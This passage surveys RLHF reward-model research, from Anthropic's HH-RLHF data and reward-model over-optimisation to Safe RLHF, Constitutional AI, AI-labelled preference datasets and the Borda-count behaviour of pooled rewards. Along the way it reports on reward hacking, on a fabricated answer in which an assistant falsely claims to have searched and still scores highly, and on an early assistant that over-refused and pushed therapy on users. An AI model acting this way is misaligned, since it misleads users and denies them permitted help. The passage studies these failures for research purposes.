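Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For the helpfulness data, they fitted a logarithmic formula to the share of choices that a reward model predicts correctly. The formula gives 72% for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. If its logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point and doubling the model's size adds half a point. Going from 72% to 80% through data alone would then take about 200 times as many comparisons, if the trend continued that far.

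More recent language models haven't improved accuracy dramatically either. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on the harmlessness half using Google's PaLM 2 models, with accuracies of 72% to 79%. No reward model can predict choices perfectly if different people would choose differently. Normally only the person who had a conversation judged its answers, so this dataset doesn't show how often people would disagree, or how close the models are to that limit.

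Accuracy also falls as the answers get better. The final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted 74% of choices correctly on held-out comparisons from the base tranche, 70% on the best-of-n tranche and 67% on the online tranche. The researchers offer three reasons why good answers are harder to tell apart: the differences are subtler, the training data contains fewer such answers, and the scores of two good answers tend to be close. A fourth reason may be that when neither answer contains an obvious mistake, more of the choice depends on taste, which a pooled score can only predict on average.

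Reward models trained on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly less well calibrated than those trained only on helpfulness data. They were underconfident, meaning people preferred the higher-scored answer a little more often than the models predicted. Even when scores are well calibrated, the differences between them may not add up over a chain of comparisons. If answer A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C, the Bradley–Terry model requires a difference of 4 between A and C, but Bai and colleagues expected the difference that matches people's choices to be smaller.

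The researchers also hired professional writers to write example answers. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful-and-harmless model's answers to the writers' 56% of the time, compared with 51% for a model trained only to be helpful. This was inconsistent with ordinary conversations, in which workers had rated the helpful-only model as the more helpful of the two. The researchers attributed the inconsistency to the writers' prompts, which differed from what crowdworkers usually asked.

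### False answers with high scores

The researchers also tested the reward model on comparisons they had written themselves to illustrate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It picked the intended answer 86% of the time. Another research group found that people averaged 75% on the same test. But the reward model got three comparisons wrong with great confidence, and all three were between an honest admission of ignorance and a detailed, well-written but misleading answer.

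In the worst example, the question was how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested Google. In the other, it claimed to have searched already and gave a fluent explanation that there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250 of them. There are actually 538, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model scored the second answer much higher.

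One possible reason is that the reward model had only seen text written by language models, while researchers had written this answer. But the crowdworkers' choices had a similar weakness. Although the instructions warned them about made-up facts and non-existent websites, they often preferred answers with broken links, which they could have checked with a click. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback no longer penalises errors once they become subtle enough, and that other methods may be better for training honesty. More annotators of the same kind wouldn't help, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person.

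### Over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning can exploit any such error, because it rewards whatever scores well. Stiennon and colleagues had seen summaries get worse while their predicted scores kept rising, which is called over-optimisation. To look for the point where it begins without paying people for more comparisons, Bai and colleagues divided their data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, and the other only scored the results.

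The two reward models' scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the score from the reward model used in training rose increasingly above the other, because the language model had learned to exploit that reward model's particular errors. Larger reward models were less prone to this than smaller ones. The penalty for drifting from the starting model did little to prevent it, because the team had set the penalty so low that it typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward.

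The test can only detect errors that the two reward models don't share. Both halves of the data came from the same workers and the same kinds of conversations, so if the workers generally favored plausible links, both scores would rise and the test wouldn't detect the error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect more systematically by replacing the annotators with a reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. At every stage, they could score the result with the gold model.

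They express the amount of optimisation as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. The square root is convenient because for small changes to a model, the reward grows in proportion to the change, while the divergence grows with its square. With the starting model's gold score set to zero, two formulas fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

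The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, differ between the two methods and can depend on the proxy. $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly it bends downwards. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and all the improvement is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the improvement is gone at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance.

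For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Choosing the best of 16 answers, as Anthropic usually did, gives 1.8, while choosing the best of 60,000 gives 10. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on results with up to 60,000.

They suggest that the two constants reflect different problems. The first is ordinary noise. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent random error, the answers with the highest proxy scores will include many whose scores were raised by error. If the error varies as much as the gold score does, only half of the predicted gain is real. Noise slows improvement, but under their assumptions about the noise it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always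 better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Larger and smaller language models over-optimised by similar amounts. In these experiments, the penalty for drifting from the starting model had no lasting benefit and only worked like stopping training earlier, although the researchers caution that this may depend on their settings.

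The labels all came from a single gold judge with fixed preferences. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require annotators with different tastes, and a reward model fitted to one person would have the same problem. But as Gao and colleagues point out, the experiments leave out the gap between what annotators choose and what they want, because the gold judge's labels were correct by definition.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of preference data to the formula. With a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, the extended formula explains 97 to 99% of the variation. Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that, for these methods, the reinforcement-learning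 formula also describes how often GPT-4 prefers the tuned model's answers as the model drifts from its starting point. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### New comparisons every week

If a reward model is unreliable on very good answers because its training data contains too few of them, one remedy is to collect more. Bai and colleagues did this with a method they call iterated online RLHF. They trained the best assistant they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added the new comparisons to the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new assistant from scratch. They repeated this about once a week. To keep the data varied, they had workers talk to several versions of the assistant at once, because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more uniform.

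Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models. To check that this wasn't just because of more data, the team compared two assistants trained on equal amounts. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the base tranche, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three tranches. Workers preferred the second. This rules out dataset size and training settings as explanations, but not a change in the workers. The researchers thought the quality of the workers had probably improved during the project, and the better answers came later.

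The formula for reinforcement learning gives an idea of why repetition helps. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a fresh reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, each step contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total is

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Compared with a single step, $k$ rounds gain $\beta d \log k$, so five rounds add $1.6\,\beta d$. Gao and colleagues, who derived this, note that it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds and that the $\alpha$ part stays the same. New comparisons reduce a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers, but workers who can't spot a false claim will miss it in every round.

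Even with weekly updates, the final reward model predicted a considerably larger improvement than crowdworkers reported when they compared versions of the assistant. Much of the discrepancy arose because the reward model scored single replies to existing conversations, whereas the assistants in the crowdworkers' tests had also written the earlier turns.

### The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

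To measure how far the two halves of the data conflict, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. Models trained on only one half were right much less than half the time on the other, so what they had learned was systematically wrong there, not just irrelevant. The better answer in the helpfulness data is usually the one that does more of what the user asked, while in the red-teaming data it is often the one that does less.

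A single reward model can still learn both, because the prompt usually makes clear which rule applies. The researchers suggest that the model first classifies a request as harmful or harmless, then scores the answer accordingly. Recognising the kind of request seems easy. They built a detector that measured how unusual a prompt was compared with the helpfulness data. Given one random prompt from each half, it rated the red-teaming prompt as more unusual about 85% of the time with no red-teaming examples, and 94% of the time with ten.

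The conflict reduced accuracy less in larger reward models. When the team gave harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model but only by 1.5% for the largest. Adding OpenAI's summary comparisons to the mixture didn't reduce accuracy on any of the tasks, so the difficulty doesn't come from combining different tasks in general.

The reward model learned both rules from the mixture, but nobody had asked the workers how to weigh one against the other. Each worker applied one criterion at a time, except that the helpfulness instructions included a line about politely refusing highly inappropriate requests. The researchers largely decided the balance by choosing how much of each kind of data to use. Later methods make this choice more explicit. For example, *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*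 (2025) treats the two as separate objectives with adjustable strengths.

An early version of the assistant gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. When the researchers scored its answers separately on the two kinds of prompts, its harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, but its helpfulness scores were unremarkable. They concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

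Harmlessness was also easier to learn than helpfulness. An assistant can do well on most red-teaming prompts by recognising that a request is harmful and declining to answer, whereas it needs knowledge to be helpful. Sidahmed and colleagues later obtained results that fit this explanation. They trained three sizes of PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning, and a judge model rated about 96% of answers as harmless for each size. On a separate helpfulness task, the largest model's answers beat a fixed baseline 63% of the time and the smallest model's only 6%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and because harm was judged yes or no, a blunt refusal could score as well as a thoughtful reply.

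### Why choosing the worse answer taught refusal

Anthropic's researchers wanted their assistant to do more than refuse harmful requests. Ideally, it would also explain why a request was harmful and perhaps persuade the person to give up the plan. They called such an assistant a "hostage negotiator", but the way they collected data made this behaviour very hard to learn.

Suppose a red-teamer asks for help with robbing a bank and gets two answers, a flat refusal and a few vague tips. The red-teamer picks the tips, because the task is to find the more harmful answer, and the conversation continues from there. The next two answers therefore follow a reply in which the assistant has already begun to help, and the red-teamer again picks the more harmful one. Training reverses the choices, so the less harmful answer in each pair counts as better, though it may still be bad. Careful, persuasive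 answers to a harmful request hardly ever appear, especially after the first turn. A reward model can therefore learn from these pairs what to avoid, but not what the best response would look like.

The way the red-teaming data was spread across the tranches made this worse. Nearly all the red-teaming comparisons used answers from the earliest model, and the online tranche, which was meant to supply very good answers, contained no red-teaming comparisons. Collecting more data by the same method would have added more bad answers.

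The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It recommended that in future, workers choose the best answer even when the request is harmful. But in early trials, workers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and also choose the least harmful answer, which led to mistakes in the data. Anthropic later used a language model for its harm labels.

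### What the public release records

Bai and colleagues released the helpfulness half with their paper and promised to release the harmlessness half later. They wanted preference data to be a public good, and suggested that an independent organisation might collect it with input from a wider range of people. Other researchers have since reused both halves, partly to study how a single reward model handles conflicting criteria.

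*torchtune.datasets.hh rlhf helpful dataset*, a documentation page for a PyTorch library for training language models, describes a standardised copy of the helpfulness half. The software expects two columns, "chosen" and "rejected", neither of which identifies the worker.

With only these columns, researchers can't fit a reward to one worker's choices, check whether a worker chose consistently, or find out how much the most prolific workers influenced the result. They also can't repeat InstructGPT's test, which measured how well reward models trained on some annotators' choices predicted the choices of others. The demographic survey was anonymous, so it can't be matched to the comparisons. Where two similar pairs have opposite labels, the cause could be a misclick, a difference in taste or a detail of the conversation.

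The dataset would have been unusually good for studying individual preferences if its two columns showed who made each choice. If the 20 most active workers made 80% of the 86,000 comparisons in the base tranche, they averaged about 3,400 each. The proxy reward models of Gao and colleagues began to do better than chance at roughly 2,000 comparisons. A reward model for one worker would probably need more than that, because a person's choices are noisier than those of the gold judge in that study, but some of Anthropic's workers may have supplied enough.

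## Separate scores for help and harm, and labels given by AI

Anthropic's first reward models combined two conflicting criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, in a single score, and the balance between them depended on the mix of training data. Some developers now give each answer separate scores for helpfulness and harm and combine them with an explicit rule. Many developers also get their labels from language models instead of crowdworkers.

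### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta used separate scores for helpfulness and safety to train the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how much better their choice was on a four-point scale. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. For safety, annotators focused on prompts meant to provoke bad answers and also recorded which answers were safe. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that people also find safer answers better. This removed the clearest cases in which annotators weighed safety against other qualities differently.

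Meta then trained one reward model for each criterion, with some data from the other mixed in. For helpfulness, it also used the strength of each preference, which Anthropic had discarded, by adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r) - m\big).$$

The margin is larger when the annotator called the chosen answer significantly better, so the model has to score the two answers further apart to reach the same loss.

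The two reward models predicted annotators' choices with these accuracies:

| | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |

Each model did best on its own criterion, but the safety model led by only 1.7 points on safety. Accuracy depended much more on how clear the choice was. The safety model correctly ranked 94% of the safety pairs in which annotators found one answer significantly better, and 55% of those in which they saw hardly any difference.

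During reinforcement learning, a rule decides which score counts. Write $R_h$ for the helpfulness score and $R_s$ for the safety score, both between 0 and 1:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15, \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an answer to the wine-stain question recommends mixing two cleaners that give off toxic gas. If it scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, its reward is 0.1. If its safety score were 0.2, its reward would be 0.9, because the rule uses only the safety score below the threshold and only the helpfulness score above it.

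On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers. Tagging risky prompts in advance catches some of the rest. However, an unsafe answer that scores above the threshold can still receive its full helpfulness score if its prompt wasn't tagged.

### One pair, two labels

Meta's annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate stages. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged the same pair of answers by both criteria. They first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 kinds of harm. They then ranked the answers for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

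To test whether this separation mattered, the team, from Peking University, also had workers give a single overall preference for answers from the first round. Workers agreed with each other 62% of the time on overall preference, compared with 69% on helpfulness alone and 67% on safety alone. Part of the disagreement in pooled choices therefore seems to come from asking for a single overall judgment. Two people can agree on which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful, but disagree about which is better overall because they weigh the criteria differently. That weighting is hidden context for a reward model trained only on overall choices. Asking separate questions removes only some of the disagreement, since workers still disagreed on about a third of those judgments.

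The team trained an ordinary reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" $C$ on the harmlessness rankings, where a higher cost means a more harmful answer. A limit on harm needs a fixed zero, which scores learned from comparisons alone don't have. The safe and unsafe labels provide one. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an answer marked unsafe and $-1$ for one marked safe. The loss is

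$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big).$$

The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the cost model still follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

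The language model should then be as helpful as possible while its average cost stays within a limit:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0,$$

where the averages run over the prompts and the model's own answers, and $d$ sets how strict the limit is. To solve this, the researchers turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

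$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)\Big].$$

$\lambda$ rises while the model's average cost is above the limit, so harm is penalised more heavily, and falls once the cost is below it, so helpfulness counts for more. Suppose a change to an answer adds 1 point of reward and 0.6 points of cost. The change is a net loss of 0.2 at $\lambda = 2$ and a net gain of 0.4 at $\lambda = 1$.

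Three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53% to 2.5% on the team's own test prompts. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and with GPT-4 as the judge, none balanced the two criteria as well as the adjustable weight.

Because the limit applies to an average, many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average with stricter guarantees. Its own method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and sets the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates an answer.

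The Peking University group then built a larger dataset, described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). It has about 167,000 comparisons, some with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and others with one overall preference. It also has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. A team of 28 annotators worked with AI to label the data, and language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts.

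Separate labels gave better results here too. One model beat its untuned version on harmlessness 94% of the time when tuned with separate labels and 89% when tuned with overall ones. But Ji and colleagues used the constrained method for the separate labels and ordinary RLHF for the overall ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the labels. Researchers still use the data. For example, the experiments in *GD²PO* (2026) use separate helpfulness and safety reward models trained on it.

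### Harm labels from written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic kept a single score but had a language model produce all the harm labels, while the helpfulness labels still came from human choices. The earlier data had rewarded evasive refusals, and they wanted an assistant that explained its objections to harmful requests.

The researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which usually complied with harmful requests. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it suggested an app. They then prompted the assistant to criticise its own answers against a written principle and rewrite them. In the wifi example, the rewrite explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. They collected four rewrites for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. People had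 written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had generated the rest. The criticisms were sometimes inaccurate or exaggerated, but the first rewrite almost always removed most of the harm. They then fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers and on helpful answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, one principle and the two answers as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label is the probability that the feedback model gives to each option. If it gives A a probability of 0.8, the loss for the pair is

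$$-0.8 \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - 0.2 \log \sigma(r_B - r_A),$$

which is lowest when A scores 1.4 points above B. A crowdworker's choice, by contrast, counts as a full vote for one answer.

In another version, the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before answering. It then nearly always gave one option a probability close to 100%, and models trained on these labels gave extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With this limit, the score difference that minimizes the loss for a pair is at most 0.4.

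Finally, the team mixed the 182,831 AI-labelled harm comparisons with 135,296 human helpfulness comparisons, trained one reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning as before. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human harm labels. The new assistants were also almost never evasive.

This comparison was somewhat biased towards the new method. The crowdworkers who judged the assistants were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers who supplied the older harm labels had no such instruction, so the older assistants had learned a different standard. This difference also shows an advantage of written principles, which researchers can edit to generate new labels without paying for another round of human comparisons.

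AI labels didn't prevent over-optimisation. With too much training, the assistant became too harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some of the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues argue that principles make training goals easier to inspect, since people can read 16 short instructions but can't summarise tens of thousands of labels. The instructions still leave a lot to the feedback model, which interprets "ethical" and "harmful" according to what it learned from its training text, much as InstructGPT's annotators had to fall back on their own preferences in borderline cases. The team admits that it chose the principles ad hoc, and thinks a wider group should rewrite them.

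Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much longer documents of this kind. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, mostly explains the reasons behind the behaviour it describes. The company uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, separates rules that users can't override from defaults they can change.

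### AI labels in open datasets

Few academic groups could afford human comparisons on the scale of Meta's, so Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the annotator in *UltraFeedback*. They took about 64,000 instructions from existing datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored the four answers together, rating each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave written reasons. The scores yield about 340,000 preference pairs, nearly three times as many as in the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data.

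To check these judgments, three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so chance agreement was 33%. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 60% of the time and with the majority of the three 69% of the time. The students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 better reflects collective preferences. That seems right, but some of the increase from 60% to 69% is expected, because a majority vote filters out individual mistakes. It also filters out individual tastes, so GPT-4's labels appear to be a cheap approximation of pooled preferences.

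A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback predicted human choices in four other datasets with an average accuracy of 67%. Adding human comparisons from three of those datasets raised this to 71%.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues checked the labels in five open datasets with an independent reward model. In UltraFeedback and three others, the model gave the chosen answer the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the labels on the other pairs are probably mistakes, but the reward model makes mistakes too, and some pairs may have no answer that everyone would prefer. The team combined the five datasets, removed pairs that failed this and other checks, and got better benchmark results from fewer pairs. This filtering may also have removed pairs that recorded unusual but genuine tastes.

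In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied similar checks to 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, human annotators verified a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had verified.

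The pipeline focuses on the current reward model's mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the reward model assigns to the verified choice in a pair. If $p$ is 0.5 or less, the program fetches the eight most similar unverified pairs for labelling. Otherwise it fetches $8(1-p)$ of them, rounded up, which is four at $p = 0.6$ and one at $p = 0.9$. Repeating this process eight times produced about a million pairs.

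The second stage involved no people. A pair kept its existing label if the reward model agreed with it. Otherwise, language models decided. The team also trained a reward model on only the human-verified pairs and used it as a further filter.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. On the benchmark that uses real people's preferences, the score improved from 64% to 77%. When the team reversed the labels of the 14 million rejected pairs and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6%.

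Human work made up a small share of the data but had a large effect. In a test of the first repetition, filtering by language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. In a second test, annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 when they had search engines, AI assistants and guidelines written for each pair. The biggest gains therefore came when annotators checked facts and followed instructions, which is closer to what OpenAI asked of its trained annotators than to recording personal preferences.

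### The missing person behind a label

In Anthropic's original data, every label began as one crowdworker's choice between two answers. For harm labels in Constitutional AI, a feedback model makes that choice by applying a written principle. Someone wrote the principle, and many people wrote the text the model learned from, but no person compared the two answers. In Coyne's terms, the feedback model is an extension of whoever wrote the principles.

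The labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, so they are at least one step further from individual choices. The Skywork data is even further removed. Its first stage produced about 1 million of the 26 million pairs, so the project's annotators can't have checked more than about 4% of them. People had originally labelled some of the pairs, but annotators or language models could overrule those labels. Liu and colleagues record attributes of each pair, such as its topic and how controversial it is, but not of the person who chose.

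A process that keeps AI labels because other models agree with them treats the less common choice as an error. This is no loss for questions whose answers don't depend on who checks them, such as whether a program runs or a date is correct. In matters of taste, however, a disagreement between two people can be real information. More AI labels of this kind would make the pooled score more precise, but they wouldn't make it possible to fit a reward to any particular user.

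### A common limit on harm

Separate scores do make one form of personalisation easier. Nothing in the objective of Safe RLHF requires everyone to have the same helpfulness reward. A developer could replace it with a reward $r_u$ for each user $u$ and keep one cost model and one limit $\tau$ for everyone:

$$\max_{\pi_u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \tau.$$

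One user could then get short, blunt answers and another long, friendly ones. A user who kept choosing dangerous answers would not loosen the limit, whereas with a single personalised score, those choices would raise the reward for such answers. Separate scores also require less data from each user, because none of the user's few choices would be needed to learn what counts as harmful.

The objection is that people also disagree about harm. *DICES Dataset* (2023) argues that work on chatbot safety has mostly neglected differences between populations. The dataset contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a large, demographically varied group of people. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) notes that the DICES dataset treats differences of opinion as diversity, not bias.

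According to *SimBench* (2025), the larger part of the dataset has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India, balanced by country and gender. In one conversation, a person confirms they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters had to decide whether the reply was unsafe for any reason, including harmful content, bias and misinformation. Some people might find the reply considerate and others cold, but neither reaction clearly makes it unsafe.

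Each question has about 72 answers on average, whereas most preference pairs have one. If opinion on a conversation is evenly split, 72 answers give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With about 36 raters per country, a gap between the two countries on a single conversation has to reach roughly 23 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The data is therefore better suited to finding patterns across many conversations than to determining opinion on any one of them.

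A pooled cost model would hide such patterns, because it would learn the same cost whether 30% of raters in each country call an answer unsafe, or 60% in one country and none in the other. The Peking University workers' 67% agreement on safety also suggests that asking about harm separately doesn't produce a single standard, even among people doing the same job under the same guidelines.

A common limit can still be justified even though people don't all agree on what is harmful. The justification is strongest when the harm would fall on someone else, since a user who is willing to receive instructions for a bomb can't accept the risk on behalf of the people nearby. It is much weaker for a crude joke that only the user will read, where the user's own judgment seems more relevant than the average judgment of 72 strangers.

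## What a single reward model learns when annotators disagree

People can reasonably disagree about whether a crude joke is acceptable, but a reward model trained on pooled preferences gives the joke a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how that score depends on the annotators, and used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data to test a method for detecting when annotators disagree.

### Hidden context in the HH data

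In the HH data, the annotator's identity and the criterion (help or harm) are hidden context, because they influence the choices but aren't inputs to the reward model.

However, the criterion is only partly hidden because the prompt usually indicates it, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also found when they trained on the original labels. The prompt indicates much less about who judged the answers.

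Hidden context also includes facts that only the annotator knows, slips, and random errors. The analysis therefore treats a careless click the same way as an unusual preference.

### What a vote share leaves open

If annotators choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, the reward model scores A higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The difference is the same whether 70% of annotators firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or every annotator wavers and chooses A 70% of the time. But giving everyone A would always disappoint 30% of people in the first case, while in the second it would suit each person slightly better than B.

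Asking annotators the same question twice would show whether a 70/30 split comes from people with firm but different preferences or from people who each waver between the options. People with firm preferences would always repeat their choice, whereas people who choose one option 70% of the time would repeat theirs only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). This test only works if the dataset records that the same person made both choices.

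Even if every annotator is consistent, their comparisons don't show how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, and answer B is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half. B is better by 1 on average. If B is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, it is worse by 1 on average. In both cases, the annotators split evenly between A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always rank answers by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

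### Pooled rewards follow the Borda count

Although a pooled reward doesn't generally rank answers by average utility, it does follow a known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average share of choices it wins against the other answers. For a set of $m$ answers,

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices between $a$ and $b$ that go to $a$, and $p(a,a)$ is set to one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted with the usual loss scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $B(a)$ is greater than $B(b)$.

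The proof uses the fact that at the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference. Setting the derivative for $r(a)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$ if it meets every other answer once. The right side is the number it wins on average in the data, which is $m\,B(a)$ minus one half. If $r(a)$ is greater than $r(b)$, the model gives $a$ a better chance than $b$ against any third answer, and a better than even chance against $b$. Its predicted total is higher than that of $b$, so its actual total and its Borda count must be higher too. Equal scores give equal totals, so ranking answers by $r$ gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

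The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly from a fixed set of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score. If some answers come up more often than others but the two in a pair are drawn independently, the result still holds with each opponent weighted by its frequency. Real reward models must compute scores from text, and their training pairs come from particular language models, so the Borda count is an approximation for them.

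*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If everyone compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest reward although most people like blue best. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives red a reward 0.31 higher than blue's, which implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when 40% actually do.

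Including green causes the error. Everyone prefers red to green, which raises red's score. Without green, blue would have won by three votes to two. So the choice of answers shown to annotators can change which one the reward model scores highest, even if nobody's opinion changes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an option can also change a Borda winner. It suggests that the Borda rule's tendency to favor broadly acceptable options may help explain why tuned models' answers can feel like a "safe average".

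### Strong preferences of a minority

Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of utility from answer A and nothing from B, while 20% gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, they choose A 80% of the time, and the pooled reward for A is higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. But A's average utility is 0.8 and B's is 2.0. Reinforcement learning would then enlarge A's lead.

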